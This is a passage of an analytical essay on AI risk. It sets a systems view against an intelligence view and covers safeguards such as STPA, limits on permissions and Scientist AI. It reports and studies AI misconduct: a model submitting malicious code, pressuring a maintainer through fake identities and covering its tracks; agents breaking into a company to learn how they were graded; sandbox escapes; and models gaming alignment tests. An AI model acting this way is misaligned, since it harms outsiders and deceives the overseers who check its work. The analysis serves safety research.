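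In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project unrelated to the test. It created false identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the submission, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

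This was a sustained plan, but the Hot Mess measure would classify most of the error as inconsistency. It would do the same for a shoplifter who deliberately steals from one shop in five. If a theft counts as 1 and an honest visit as 0, the average is 0.2, bias² is 0.04 and the total error is 0.2. Bias² is therefore 20% of the error, and the other 80% counts as incoherence. In general, if someone does harm in a fraction p of their attempts at the same task, their incoherence is 1 − p. In its reply to RobertM, the team acknowledged that it hadn't studied whether errors within a single attempt are related.

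Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, reran the incident for AISI in a simulation with no internet access. They started from the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the code and edited the model's summary of its earlier work. The edits gave up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. In another version, they also added a section telling the model not to attack. They then wrote 100 new simulated challenges and ran Mythos 5 on each of them five times. The shoplifter's formula gives these figures:

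| Test of Mythos 5 | Runs with harmful behaviour | Error incoherence |
|---|---|---|
| The original challenge in July | 9 of 43 | 79% |
| New simulated challenges | 60% | 40% at most |
| Rerun of the incident with 16 pieces of information | 25 of 25 | 0% |
| The same rerun with an instruction not to attack | 3 of 25 | 88% |

The July figure treats all 43 runs as attempts at one task. The figure for the new challenges would be below 40% if the attacks were concentrated in some of them.

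Telling Mythos 5 not to attack made it much safer but raised its incoherence from 0% to 88%. A high incoherence figure therefore can't be judged good or bad without knowing how often the model fails and how much harm its failures do. The model was also less predictable about starting an attack than about continuing one. Most of the July runs never turned to outsiders, but once a run was about to submit the code, evidence that the target was a real person made no difference.

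### Saying one thing and doing another

When given enough of the added information and asked separately, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and fell outside its task, but it kept attacking. Five of the six other models in this comparison showed a similar gap between their answers and their actions, though the size of the gap depended partly on the wording of the question.

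In the Hot Mess study, Hägele and colleagues asked Sonnet 4 about being disconnected, and it switched between two answers on almost every attempt. This is weak evidence that it had no settled aim of staying switched on. If a model can correctly describe an action as harmful and then take it, its answers to a questionnaire are a poor guide to its behaviour during a long task.

Mythos 5's mistakes about its target all favored the conclusion that the maintainer was part of the simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real, and all of them supported this conclusion. For example, Mythos 5 took the project's file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign of a planted target, though many human programmers keep such a file.

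Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" because the model's conclusion always let it carry on with its task. Part of the pattern may come from how they looked for it. They knew that the maintainer was real, and people notice bad arguments more easily when the conclusion is false. But that doesn't explain why Mythos 5 gave more of these arguments than less capable Claude models. The researchers suspect that training rewarded models for reaching convenient conclusions, but call their evidence fairly indirect because they lack information about how Anthropic trained the model.

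### How each view explains the incident

Someone who holds the systems view will point to how AISI set up the test. AISI had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the safeguards that normally block dangerous cyber activity. In some runs, it had misconfigured the instructions so that the challenge seemed to have no permitted solution. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive outsiders, and no system monitored the runs in real time. The behaviour went on from 25 to 28 July, but AISI stopped everything within about an hour of its security team noticing. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), UK AISI wrote that test environments must prevent harm "regardless of whether they behave as expected", which is what the systems view recommends.

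The incident doesn't fit Perrow's theory very well, though, because the internet connection surprised nobody. AISI had accepted the risk of internet access with weaker models and, by its own account, didn't reconsider it soon enough. Four earlier incidents in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) fit better. In those, a faulty set-up connected Claude models to the internet after they had been told they had no access.

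Open access can't be the whole explanation. Mythos 5 acted against outsiders in 21% of its runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 3%, while the other five models never did in their 44 runs. Some of the runs that went wrong also had the instructions needed to solve the challenge properly. Mythos 5's abilities or training also mattered. Järviniemi and colleagues found that when it held back in the new simulated challenges, the main reason it gave was a practical obstacle, not that an attack would be wrong. Several later Claude models attacked much less often, but they also suspected more often that someone was testing their alignment.

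The intelligence view better explains the behaviour during the run. Unlike Wiener's factory, Mythos 5 tried to conceal what it had done when someone challenged it. This required a fair understanding of how software projects decide whom to trust, which no narrow code-scanning tool would have. AISI describes the deception as a by-product of pursuing the task, which is close to MIRI's argument that a system trained to get around obstacles will treat people as obstacles too.

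But Mythos 5 was apparently pursuing the goal AISI had given it, completing the challenge. Järviniemi and colleagues think the bias in its reasoning came from a drive to finish assigned tasks, though they admit this is hard to establish. The failure was therefore consistent and purposeful, with no sign of a secret aim, and most resembles the failures from badly chosen training goals that Hägele and colleagues still worry about. The maintainer stopped it by reading the code and rejecting it, but AISI warns that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on people's vigilance, and that no technical barrier would reliably hold back a more capable agent.

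## Does danger rise gradually with capability, or only past a threshold?

"Danger" covers four things: what a system can do, how often it misbehaves, what it has access to, and how widely people use it. A new model can be safer on one of these and more dangerous on another, but in its warning about more capable agents, AISI treats danger as something that grows with capability.

Suppose a company runs an AI system 1,000 times and it misbehaves in 1% of those runs. That makes 10 failures. A better system that misbehaves in only 0.01% of runs will produce 100 failures if people run it a million times. A rough formula covers all four quantities:

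expected harm = number of runs × failure rate × average harm per failure

How much harm a single failure does depends on both the system's capability and its access. Deleting a hospital database does more harm than sending a hundred rude emails, but a system can delete the database only if it has both the skill and the password.

Access can matter more than anything else. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts of its models' work and found four break-ins to outside systems, about one in 120 million, all in the tests with the faulty internet set-up. An earlier search, limited to about 141,000 transcripts from tests where Claude might have had internet access, found three of them, one in 47,000. In AISI's July test, where internet access was deliberately turned on, Anthropic counts nine in 43. The models and tasks differed, so these figures don't isolate the effect of access, but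 a model that can't reach outside systems can't attack them, however badly it behaves.

A more capable model can also refuse harmful requests more often. OpenAI tested its models with jailbreaks, which are attempts to get round a model's rules. GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests for help with hacking, while the weaker GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Sol failed to refuse almost five times as often, but Astra would still be more dangerous if each of its failures did more than five times as much harm.

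In their simplest forms, the systems view is that harm grows gradually with access and use, while the intelligence view is that harm jumps once people can no longer correct the system.

### Sudden changes in small programs

Abrupt changes can happen in programs without general intelligence. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied four simulations: road traffic, a Covid epidemic, a diabetic patient's blood sugar and the video game Riverraid. They used nine proxy rewards, each slightly different from the true reward. Some proxies gave the right things the wrong weights, some measured the wrong thing, and one measured the right thing in too small an area. They trained programs by trial and error to score well on a proxy, then scored them on the true reward. They repeated this with increasingly large neural networks, the largest of which were between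 a hundred and ten thousand times the size of the smallest.

In five of the nine cases, larger networks scored worse on the true reward, and in four of those five the fall was sudden.

The clearest case is a motorway with a slip road, where programs controlled the joining cars. The true reward was a short average journey, and the proxy was a high average speed. Programs with small networks let the cars merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Programs with larger networks stopped them on the slip road indefinitely. Suppose nine cars are on the motorway and one wants to join. If it merges and everyone slows to 50 km/h, the average speed is 50 km/h. If it stops and the others drive at 60 km/h, the average rises to 54 km/h, but the stopped car never completes its journey.

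Checking the proxy beforehand would not have revealed most of these problems, because the proxy and the true reward were positively correlated in all but one of the cases Pan and colleagues examined. They also tried to detect bad programs by comparing their actions with those of a trusted smaller program, but every detector scored below 60% on at least one task, when guessing would score 50%.

But a lower true reward doesn't always mean more danger. In the epidemic simulation, the larger network brought in restrictions earlier, which kept both hospital use and the average level of restrictions low. It lost points only because the true reward included a political penalty for acting before people could see a reason to. The larger network treating the diabetic patient lowered the risk of dangerously low blood sugar, but scored worse because it used more insulin than a patient short of money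 might want to pay for. Many people would prefer the larger network in both cases. In Riverraid, a proxy that rewarded staying alive and not shooting did no harm, because better pilots also passed more checkpoints and so earned more points.

The traffic result still matters to this debate because a program that could only speed up and slow down crossed a sharp threshold, though people often take such thresholds as a sign that the intelligence view is right.

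### Smooth decline in language models

Experiments on language models found a much smoother pattern. Companies often train these models with a reward model, a second AI that predicts how much people would like an answer. The 2022 study *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* measured what happens when a language model is optimised too hard against a reward model. Asking people to judge every answer would have cost too much, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model instead. They trained proxy reward models on its judgements, optimised language models against the proxies, and checked the results with the gold model.

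They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model itself. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite. For best-of-n, a simple formula predicted the gold score well:

change in gold score = d × (α − β × d)

Here d measures how far the answers have moved from what the model would ordinarily write (it is the square root of a standard measure called KL divergence). The constants α and β depend on such things as the proxy's size and training data. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, to take invented values, the formula gives:

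| Answers to choose from | Distance d | Change in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.75 |
| About 150 | 2 | 1 |
| About 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 |
| About 24 million | 4 | 0 |

The proxy score would rise all the way down the table, while the gold score rises, levels off and then falls gradually. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve, with log d in place of the second d.

Larger language models gave better answers and gained less from optimisation, but they overoptimised by about the same amount as smaller ones. The gap between proxy and gold scores was similar, and the gold score peaked at about the same distance from the models' starting behaviour. These results seem to conflict with those of Pan and colleagues, but this study compared models that had moved equally far from their starting behaviour. Pan and colleagues let each network move as far as optimising the proxy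 took it, and a larger network may be able to move further.

The problem can even be worse in weaker models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same curve in methods that use no separate reward model. It also found that smaller models relied more on simple features such as answer length. Correcting for length didn't fix the problem and may have made it worse.

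*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) also found a smooth pattern, using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. Its law, which also accounts for the amount of feedback used to train the proxy, explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. But the gold model is a stand-in for people, so a bad answer that both models scored highly would count as good.

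### When a model can reach the people who grade it

In all these experiments, the worst a model could do was write a bad answer or delay a simulated driver, but the models of 2026 can do more harm. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, explains that a large model that hacks its reward learns to look good to whoever is checking. This rarely looks like a complete failure at the task, and early in training it usually goes along with real improvement.

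The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, assessed AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. According to URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment · May 2026* (2026), a summary of that report, 16% of the agents' successes on hard tasks involved cheating. This figure can't show whether cheating rises with capability. Cheating helps a model most on tasks it can't do honestly, so a stronger model might cheat less on the same tasks, but people would then give it harder ones.

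The harm from a single hack has grown, though. In Pan and colleagues' experiment, some of the Riverraid programs found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, where it could survive indefinitely without shooting. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes how, in 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents gained internet access during a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to find out how OpenAI was grading them. Both the game programs and the agents found ways to score that their designers hadn't intended, but the programs could reach only a bug in their simulator, while the agents had the skill and the connection to attack a real company.

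### The Zero Energy test

The best recent evidence for a threshold comes from a hacking test. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, AISI's simulation of an attack on a small, poorly defended company. AISI then built harder networks, and the hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models broke into it in every run they completed, without human help, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

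AISI had spent five months on the network and had expected it to hold for much longer. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives these figures:

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | None | 11 of 11 completed | 12 of 12 |
| Median time | – | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost | – | $429 | $168 |

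The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour AISI hadn't seen in its simulated networks before. However, AISI had again switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a set-up error gave the model a head start. A real company might have noticed the intrusion during those 15 hours.

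The separate skills behind the jump from never to always improved much less. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a report by the AI security company Irregular, compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on short individual tasks. Average success rose from 94% to 100% in simulated network attacks, from 85% to 100% in finding and exploiting software flaws, and from 51% to 52% in evading detection.

Small improvements like these can produce a sudden change in the final result, because a long attack fails if any essential step fails. Suppose an attack has 50 such steps and the attacker gets one try at each:

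| Success at each step | Success at the whole attack |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 8% |
| 99% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 95% |

Real attackers can retry some steps, which would move the jump to a lower level of skill but not remove it. A pass-or-fail score also doesn't show how far a failing model got, so someone who saw only whether each model broke in would conclude that a new ability had appeared suddenly, when much of it might have been there for months.

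Each threshold also applies to a particular target. Mythos Preview passed the threshold for a weakly defended network in April, and *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a later version succeeded there six times in ten, up from three. With so few attempts, luck could explain the difference. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra still couldn't successfully attack fully hardened targets. Companies' networks vary enormously in how well they are defended, so the number that a model could break into probably rises fairly steadily as models improve, even if each network goes from safe to unsafe quite quickly. That number would jump, though, if a model could beat a defence that thousands of companies share.

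### When weakness is the main safeguard

Low capability can keep a badly behaved system safe, but only while the capability stays low. Anthropic's rating of the risk that misalignment in its models would lead to catastrophe rose from "very low" to "low" in August 2026, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues separately that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment is unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the damage from some kinds of it.

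In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less weight to the safeguards or the models' training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing.

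If they are right, the risk could rise without any model behaving worse, because a more capable model could do more harm with the same faults. That fits the intelligence view better than the idea that access and scale explain everything. It doesn't show that the rise would be sudden, although Anthropic lists sudden changes in ability or behaviour as a limitation of its own argument.

It may also be hard to tell when a model has passed a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considered the risk from AI speeding up AI research. It agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic's best tests of this ability had saturated, meaning that models scored too highly for the tests to separate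 strong models from stronger ones.

### Better behaviour, or better at spotting tests?

More capable models don't always misbehave more. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, judges Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, to be moderately more capable than the model before it. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reports that it also finds more software flaws and less often breaks out of sandboxes, which are closed computing environments meant to isolate a program. Anthropic deliberately weakened a sandbox and counted how often each model used passwords or files from outside it. Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5, according to the news site Help Net Security.

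That is a thirteenfold improvement on Mythos 5, so people would have to use the new model about 13 times as much to get the same number of incidents. Taken at face value, the improvement is good evidence that misbehaviour need not rise with capability.

However, Mythos 5.2 also appears more likely to recognise a test. The LessWrong user cheema (2026) examines Anthropic's figures on this in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. An investigator with tools for reading a model's internal activity reviewed transcripts from a behavioural audit, and a judge scored them from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model had treated the situation as a test and this had affected a real choice. Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

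If Mythos 5.2 recognised 43% of the sandbox scenarios as tests, the same share as in the audit, and behaved perfectly in all of them, then every incident came from the other 57%. The incident rate in those scenarios would be 3.1% ÷ 0.57, or about 5.4%, which is still far below Mythos 5's 39%. For its true rate to be as high as Mythos 5's, Mythos 5.2 would have had to recognise about 92% of the scenarios as tests and behave perfectly in them. Test awareness at the level found in the audit therefore couldn't explain most of the improvement, but the model may have recognised the sandbox scenarios more or less easily than those in the audit.

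Awareness could also make a model behave worse. In the July 2026 incident, Mythos 5 repeatedly argued that its target was part of a simulation and kept attacking. A model that believes nothing is real may take risks it would avoid in ordinary work. As cheema points out, Anthropic gave little or no estimate of the effect's direction or size.

According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better in reruns of that incident because of improved training or because they were aware of being tested. Both could be true, since training might teach a model to recognise tests as well as to behave. Cotra (2026) similarly suggests in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that models may simply have learned to game companies' alignment tests.

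Researchers could get a clearer answer by running the same scenarios with and without signs that they are tests, or by suppressing the internal activity associated with suspicion. If behaviour hardly changed, the 3.1% figure would be much stronger evidence.

### How bad could one failure be?

Neither view's simplest prediction fits these results. Access made a great difference, as the systems view predicts, but capability also mattered, since GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra faced the same network and only Astra got in. The intelligence view is right that ability can cross a threshold suddenly, but the traffic program also crossed one suddenly. No model has crossed the threshold most important to the intelligence view, where people can no longer stop or correct a system, so existing evidence can't show how steeply danger would rise there.

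If such a threshold exists, a low failure rate offers much less protection past it. While people can repair each failure, halving the rate roughly halves the harm. If a single failure could be permanent, the harm depends on whether even one occurs. With a one-in-a-million chance of such a failure in each run, the chance of at least one in a million runs is 63%. Actual use is much larger than a million runs, since Anthropic's search alone covered 481 million transcripts. Halving the failure rate would lower the 63% only to 39%, and running the model twice as often would bring it back to 63%.

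In *Does most AI x-risk come from mostly-aligned models?*, RohanS (2026) thinks the chance of an existential catastrophe from misalignment could exceed 10% even if people only ever build AIs that do roughly what they should on the vast majority of inputs. The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt tentatively replied that most of the risk comes from AIs that consistently have large unintended goals, and that rare lapses mainly make people more likely to end up with such AIs. His view seems more likely to be right about a takeover that takes months, because a model that lapsed once in a million runs would have to keep lapsing or change something that outlasted the lapse. But a single lapse would be enough if the model had access to something that could do permanent damage within hours.

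## Which safeguards follow from each view?

Suppose a network of ten hospitals uses an AI agent to read its stock records, forecast demand for medicines, buy them and move them between hospitals. A serious error could kill patients within hours, though it couldn't threaten humanity. Someone who holds the systems view would look for safeguards first in everything around the agent, such as the stock records and the pharmacists, while someone who holds the intelligence view would start with the model inside it.

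### Finding hazards before an accident

Nancy Leveson, the safety engineer who is more optimistic than Perrow, developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method for the first approach. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) treats safety as a problem of control. An accident can happen even when every part works, if the people or software in charge give the wrong command or have the wrong information.

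The hospitals would first list losses, meaning outcomes they refuse to accept, such as a patient dying for lack of a medicine. They would then list hazards, which are states of the system that lead to a loss in the worst conditions, such as a hospital having less than two days' supply of an essential medicine. An outbreak of meningitis isn't a hazard in this sense, because the hospitals can't control it. A faulty forecast is only a possible cause of a hazard, and a team that started from it might overlook other causes.

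The team then draws a diagram of who controls what. The chief pharmacist sets the agent's limits, the agent sends commands to suppliers and the warehouse, and stock counts come back. Each command can be unsafe in four ways:

| How the command is unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The agent doesn't give it | It orders no insulin although a hospital has one day's supply left. |
| The agent gives it | It moves antibiotics out of a hospital that has an outbreak. |
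| The timing or order is wrong | It sends supplies away before their replacements arrive. |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | It keeps rationing a medicine after the shortage has ended. |

The team lists these commands even if an existing safeguard ought to catch them, since the safeguard might not work.

People's commands to the agent can also be unsafe. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied STPA to an AI coding agent at a hypothetical but typical AI company. One unsafe command was a shutdown that came after the agent had done harm, because the company was slow to decide or a warning was waiting in a queue. A pharmacist with a stop button would also act too late if the list of purchases arrived the next morning.

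The next step is to find causes. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Introduction*, gives the example of a spacecraft whose legs vibrated as they unfolded during its descent. The sensors registered this as a touchdown, so the computer switched off the thrusters in mid-air. Similarly, a scanner might count 3,000 vials of insulin into a warehouse. If the fridge later fails and the insulin spoils, the stock record still shows 3,000 vials, so the agent orders none. As *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) points out, an AI can work exactly as its developers trained it to and still lead to a hazard.

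Finally, the team turns each unsafe command into a constraint. The agent must not move an essential medicine if that would leave a hospital with less than two days' supply. The second constraint is that if supplies fall that low anyway, somebody must find out within an hour and send more. The ordering software should enforce the first constraint from outside the agent, like the interlock at the railway junction. The insulin problem needs better information, so the stock record should include the fridge's temperature.

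Hospital staff can do this kind of analysis. *Systems‐theoretic process analysis of a CT‐guided online adaptive radiation therapy system* describes a team of five physicists, including a trainee, and two specialists in planning radiation doses. They began before the clinic treated its first patient with the system and continued through the first year. In *A prospective hazard analysis of real‐time adaptive helical tomotherapy*, outside specialists worked with physicists and radiation therapists at a large public hospital. Google's reliability engineers have also adopted Leveson's methods, according to USENIX, an association for computing professionals.

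STPA doesn't show how likely an accident is, though. Carlucci and colleagues didn't rank the hazards they found, because they had no data on how often such hazards occur. They also accept that other analysts could draw the system differently and find different hazards.

### Slack, permissions and pauses

Slack, such as reserve stock, gives people time to correct a mistake. Suppose an error by the agent halves the network's deliveries of a medicine. A three-day reserve would last six days, and a 14-day reserve would last 28. But reserves cost money, medicines expire, and large reserves can worsen a national shortage.

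Limiting the agent's permissions reduces the harm any error can do. It could be restricted to buying listed medicines from approved suppliers, up to a daily limit, with no way to edit the stock records or its own limits. Someone also needs the authority to reduce its permissions later. Carlucci and colleagues found that the safety documents AI companies publish name someone who can widen a model's use but nobody who can narrow it. The companies may have such a person without saying so.

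An automatic pause could hold any order that is more than five times the usual size. The five-second trading pause that helped end the flash crash did little harm, but a pause in ordering could cause the shortage it was meant to prevent. When the agent stops, the network should therefore fall back on a simple rule, such as repeating last week's orders.

Using different suppliers and AI models makes it less likely that one fault will affect everything. If the agent misses one dangerous shortage in 100, and a checker built on an unrelated model independently misses one in 100, both will miss about one in 10,000. A second copy of the same model would tend to miss the same shortages. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) mentions a faulty update to one security program that disrupted transport and financial markets in 2024. The paper says the update stopped a large fraction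 of the world's computers, but Microsoft put the figure at under 1% of Windows machines, which makes the example stronger because so few computers caused so much disruption.

Even varied safeguards can weaken together. Carlucci and colleagues describe how pressure to get more done might lead the people who set a company's rules to grant exceptions, remove alarms that never seem to find anything, and give reviewers more work. Suppose five independent checks each catch 90% of dangerous orders, so one in 100,000 gets past them all. If each check's catch rate falls to 70%, about one in 410 gets through, more than 200 times as many. Carlucci and colleagues worked from public documents and haven't confirmed that this happens in practice, but it's easy to imagine in a busy pharmacy.

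### Lessons from earlier disasters

Kroll and colleagues argue that a more accurate AI system isn't necessarily a safer one. They think AI developers have yet to learn six lessons from past disasters: organisations misjudge risks, reward the wrong things, rush, suppress bad news, assume that safe parts make a safe system, and leave operators to take the blame.

One of their examples of misjudged risk is an American program that chose patients for extra care by predicting what their healthcare would cost. Black patients spent less than other patients with equivalent conditions, so the program underestimated their needs, even though its developers were worried about bias. The medicine agent could make the same mistake if it allocated supplies by past use, and would then send less to a hospital that had used less because it often ran out.

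Silicon Valley Bank is an example of suppressed bad news. Its risk department found that a rise in interest rates could do serious damage, then changed the assumptions in its risk model. About two and a half years later, after rates had risen, the bank collapsed. Aviation and medicine protect people who report mistakes and near misses. Hospitals that let an AI agent place orders could do the same for their staff, but the reports have to lead to action. For example, the hospitals could agree in advance that after three serious near misses in a month, the agent goes back to drafting orders for a person to approve. Large technology companies use a similar rule, called an error budget, to delay new features once a service has failed too often.

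Approval by a person can be little more than a way to assign blame. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a woman pushing a bicycle, and prosecutors charged the safety driver, although the car's software had also failed to recognise her. A pharmacist who had to approve 400 of the agent's orders in an eight-hour day would have 72 seconds for each, so she would have little chance of finding the mistakes she was responsible for.

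Perrow warned that added safety devices can themselves cause accidents. Kroll and colleagues, following Leveson, answer that a new control can help if engineers derive it from an explicit model of the whole system and keep checking it against that model. They prefer redesigns that remove a hazard, since these reduce both risk and complexity. They also warn that people may take a completed analysis as proof of safety.

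They reject questions about disasters from hypothetical future AI because they think these questions distract from the systems people already use. Their lessons still apply to the organisations that build and test advanced AI. AISI, for example, misjudged a risk when it left internet access on for stronger models. But none of the six lessons deals with a component that tries to deceive the people checking it, as Mythos 5 has already done.

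### Safeguards on the model itself

If the medicine agent runs on a general model, it may be able to break into a supplier's website or persuade a pharmacist to raise the agent's spending limit. The safeguards in STPA would still be useful, but someone who holds the intelligence view would want to know whether the model could bypass them.

The developer could address this directly by testing for dangerous capabilities before release, such as whether the model can hack a simulated supplier, deceive staff or copy itself to another computer. The medicine agent could cause harm both through the model's competence and through feedback and unforeseen interactions. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* recommends capability tests for the first kind of harm and methods like STPA for the second.

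Developers can also work on the model's aims. They could simulate a shortage, block an urgent order and see whether the agent asks for help or uses another department's account. If it uses the account, they could train it to ask for help instead. But a model that recognises the test may behave differently in a real shortage, and a few hundred simulations can't cover everything that might happen in ten hospitals.

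Limits on autonomy matter most if this training fails. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) suggests restricting an agent to one field of knowledge, limiting its possible actions and how far ahead it can plan, and having another AI block dangerous actions. An agent that managed medicine supplies and planned one week at a time would have less scope for a long, harmful scheme. But it also couldn't build up stock in autumn for the winter flu season, so a person would have to do that.

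The most drastic measure is to stop developing AI past a set level of ability, which MIRI wants governments to do by international agreement. It is the only one of these measures that doesn't depend on controlling a system more capable than people. But governments would have to agree on the level and measure it reliably, and some of the best capability tests already fail to distinguish strong models from stronger ones. A halt also wouldn't make the hospitals' existing agent any safer.

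### Avoiding the dangerous combination

Some researchers want the benefits of advanced AI without building powerful general agents. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler proposed many separate AI services, each of which would finish a limited task and stop. One service could forecast demand for medicines, another compare prices and a third plan deliveries. Some services might be superhuman at their tasks, and others could develop new services, but no single agent would need to run everything.

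The main objection is that people would have reasons to connect the services. If a manager got tired of copying forecasts into the price service and let software do it, the collection could soon be ordering medicines by itself. Like the company in Carlsmith's example, it could pursue a goal that none of its parts had. The connections would also create more opportunities for the unexpected interactions that Perrow describes.

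Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and colleagues (2025) propose building AI without goals of its own. They say that dangerous agency needs intelligence, ways to act and goals, and that removing any one would prevent most kinds of loss of control. Their "Scientist AI" would be very intelligent but would only estimate probabilities. For example, a pharmacist could ask it how likely one hospital is to run out of insulin if 500 vials go to another. It would have no preference about which hospital gets them.

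The Scientist AI would also account for its own uncertainty. Suppose two explanations fit the evidence about a batch of medicine equally well, but one implies no risk to patients and the other a 20% risk. A system that used only the first would rate the batch as safe, while the Scientist AI would average the two and report a 10% risk. A hospital could use it as a guardrail that blocks an AI agent's orders when their estimated risk is too high. The guardrail would have to be at least as capable as the agent, or the agent might get around it.

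Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, make the formal case for this design. Developers would train the system to distinguish "the supplier said the delivery will come on Tuesday" from "the delivery will come on Tuesday", so that it explains what people say instead of imitating them. They would never reward it for what happened after it gave an answer. The paper's main result is a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

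chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

Suppose all the predictors that training could start from are grouped by how inaccurate they are. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and C is the most that training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated mistakes. If a random predictor had a one-in-ten chance of wrongly approving each of 20 dangerous orders, it would approve all of them only once in 10²⁰ tries. But that calculation assumes the mistakes are independent, and a single false belief about insulin could lead the predictor to wrongly approve all 20. The paper gives reasons to expect C and R to be small but doesn't measure either, so showing that a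 real system is safe would still require experiments.

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), an announcement from Bengio's non-profit, says there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. This is plausible for the danger the paper studies, a predictor that develops hidden goals. The argument doesn't cover misuse, interactions between several predictors, or agents that people build from a predictor. It also doesn't cover honest mistakes, such as a wrong dose at a hospital, which could be just as deadly as a dishonest answer.

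The main objection to the design concerns the last exclusion. The 2025 paper acknowledges that someone could turn the Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do to reach a goal, then carrying out the answers automatically. Bengio has since extended the design, and believes the predictor can become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him in April 2026 for the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, reports that critics doubt the approach would be as sound in practice and think it might come too late to matter.

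*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) argues against combining high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence in one system. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technology, thinks systems with only one of these properties cause the fewest problems. For example, a script that reorders bandages is autonomous, and a program that forecasts better than every pharmacist is highly intelligent in its own field. In an interview with the podcast network TWiT, he called the combination of all three "something that we haven't seen before", though agents like Mythos 5 have since come much closer to it.

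*Keep the Future Human* proposes hard global limits to keep AI's general ability at roughly the human level, leaving room for controllable tools. It argues that this would take less international cooperation than people might think. The main objection is that capability, generality and autonomy are easy to combine. A company with a capable general model can make it autonomous by running it in a loop and giving it passwords, and it has a strong commercial reason to do so. The limits would therefore have to apply to the models themselves, and competing countries would have to trust each other to keep to them.

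### Where the safeguards fail

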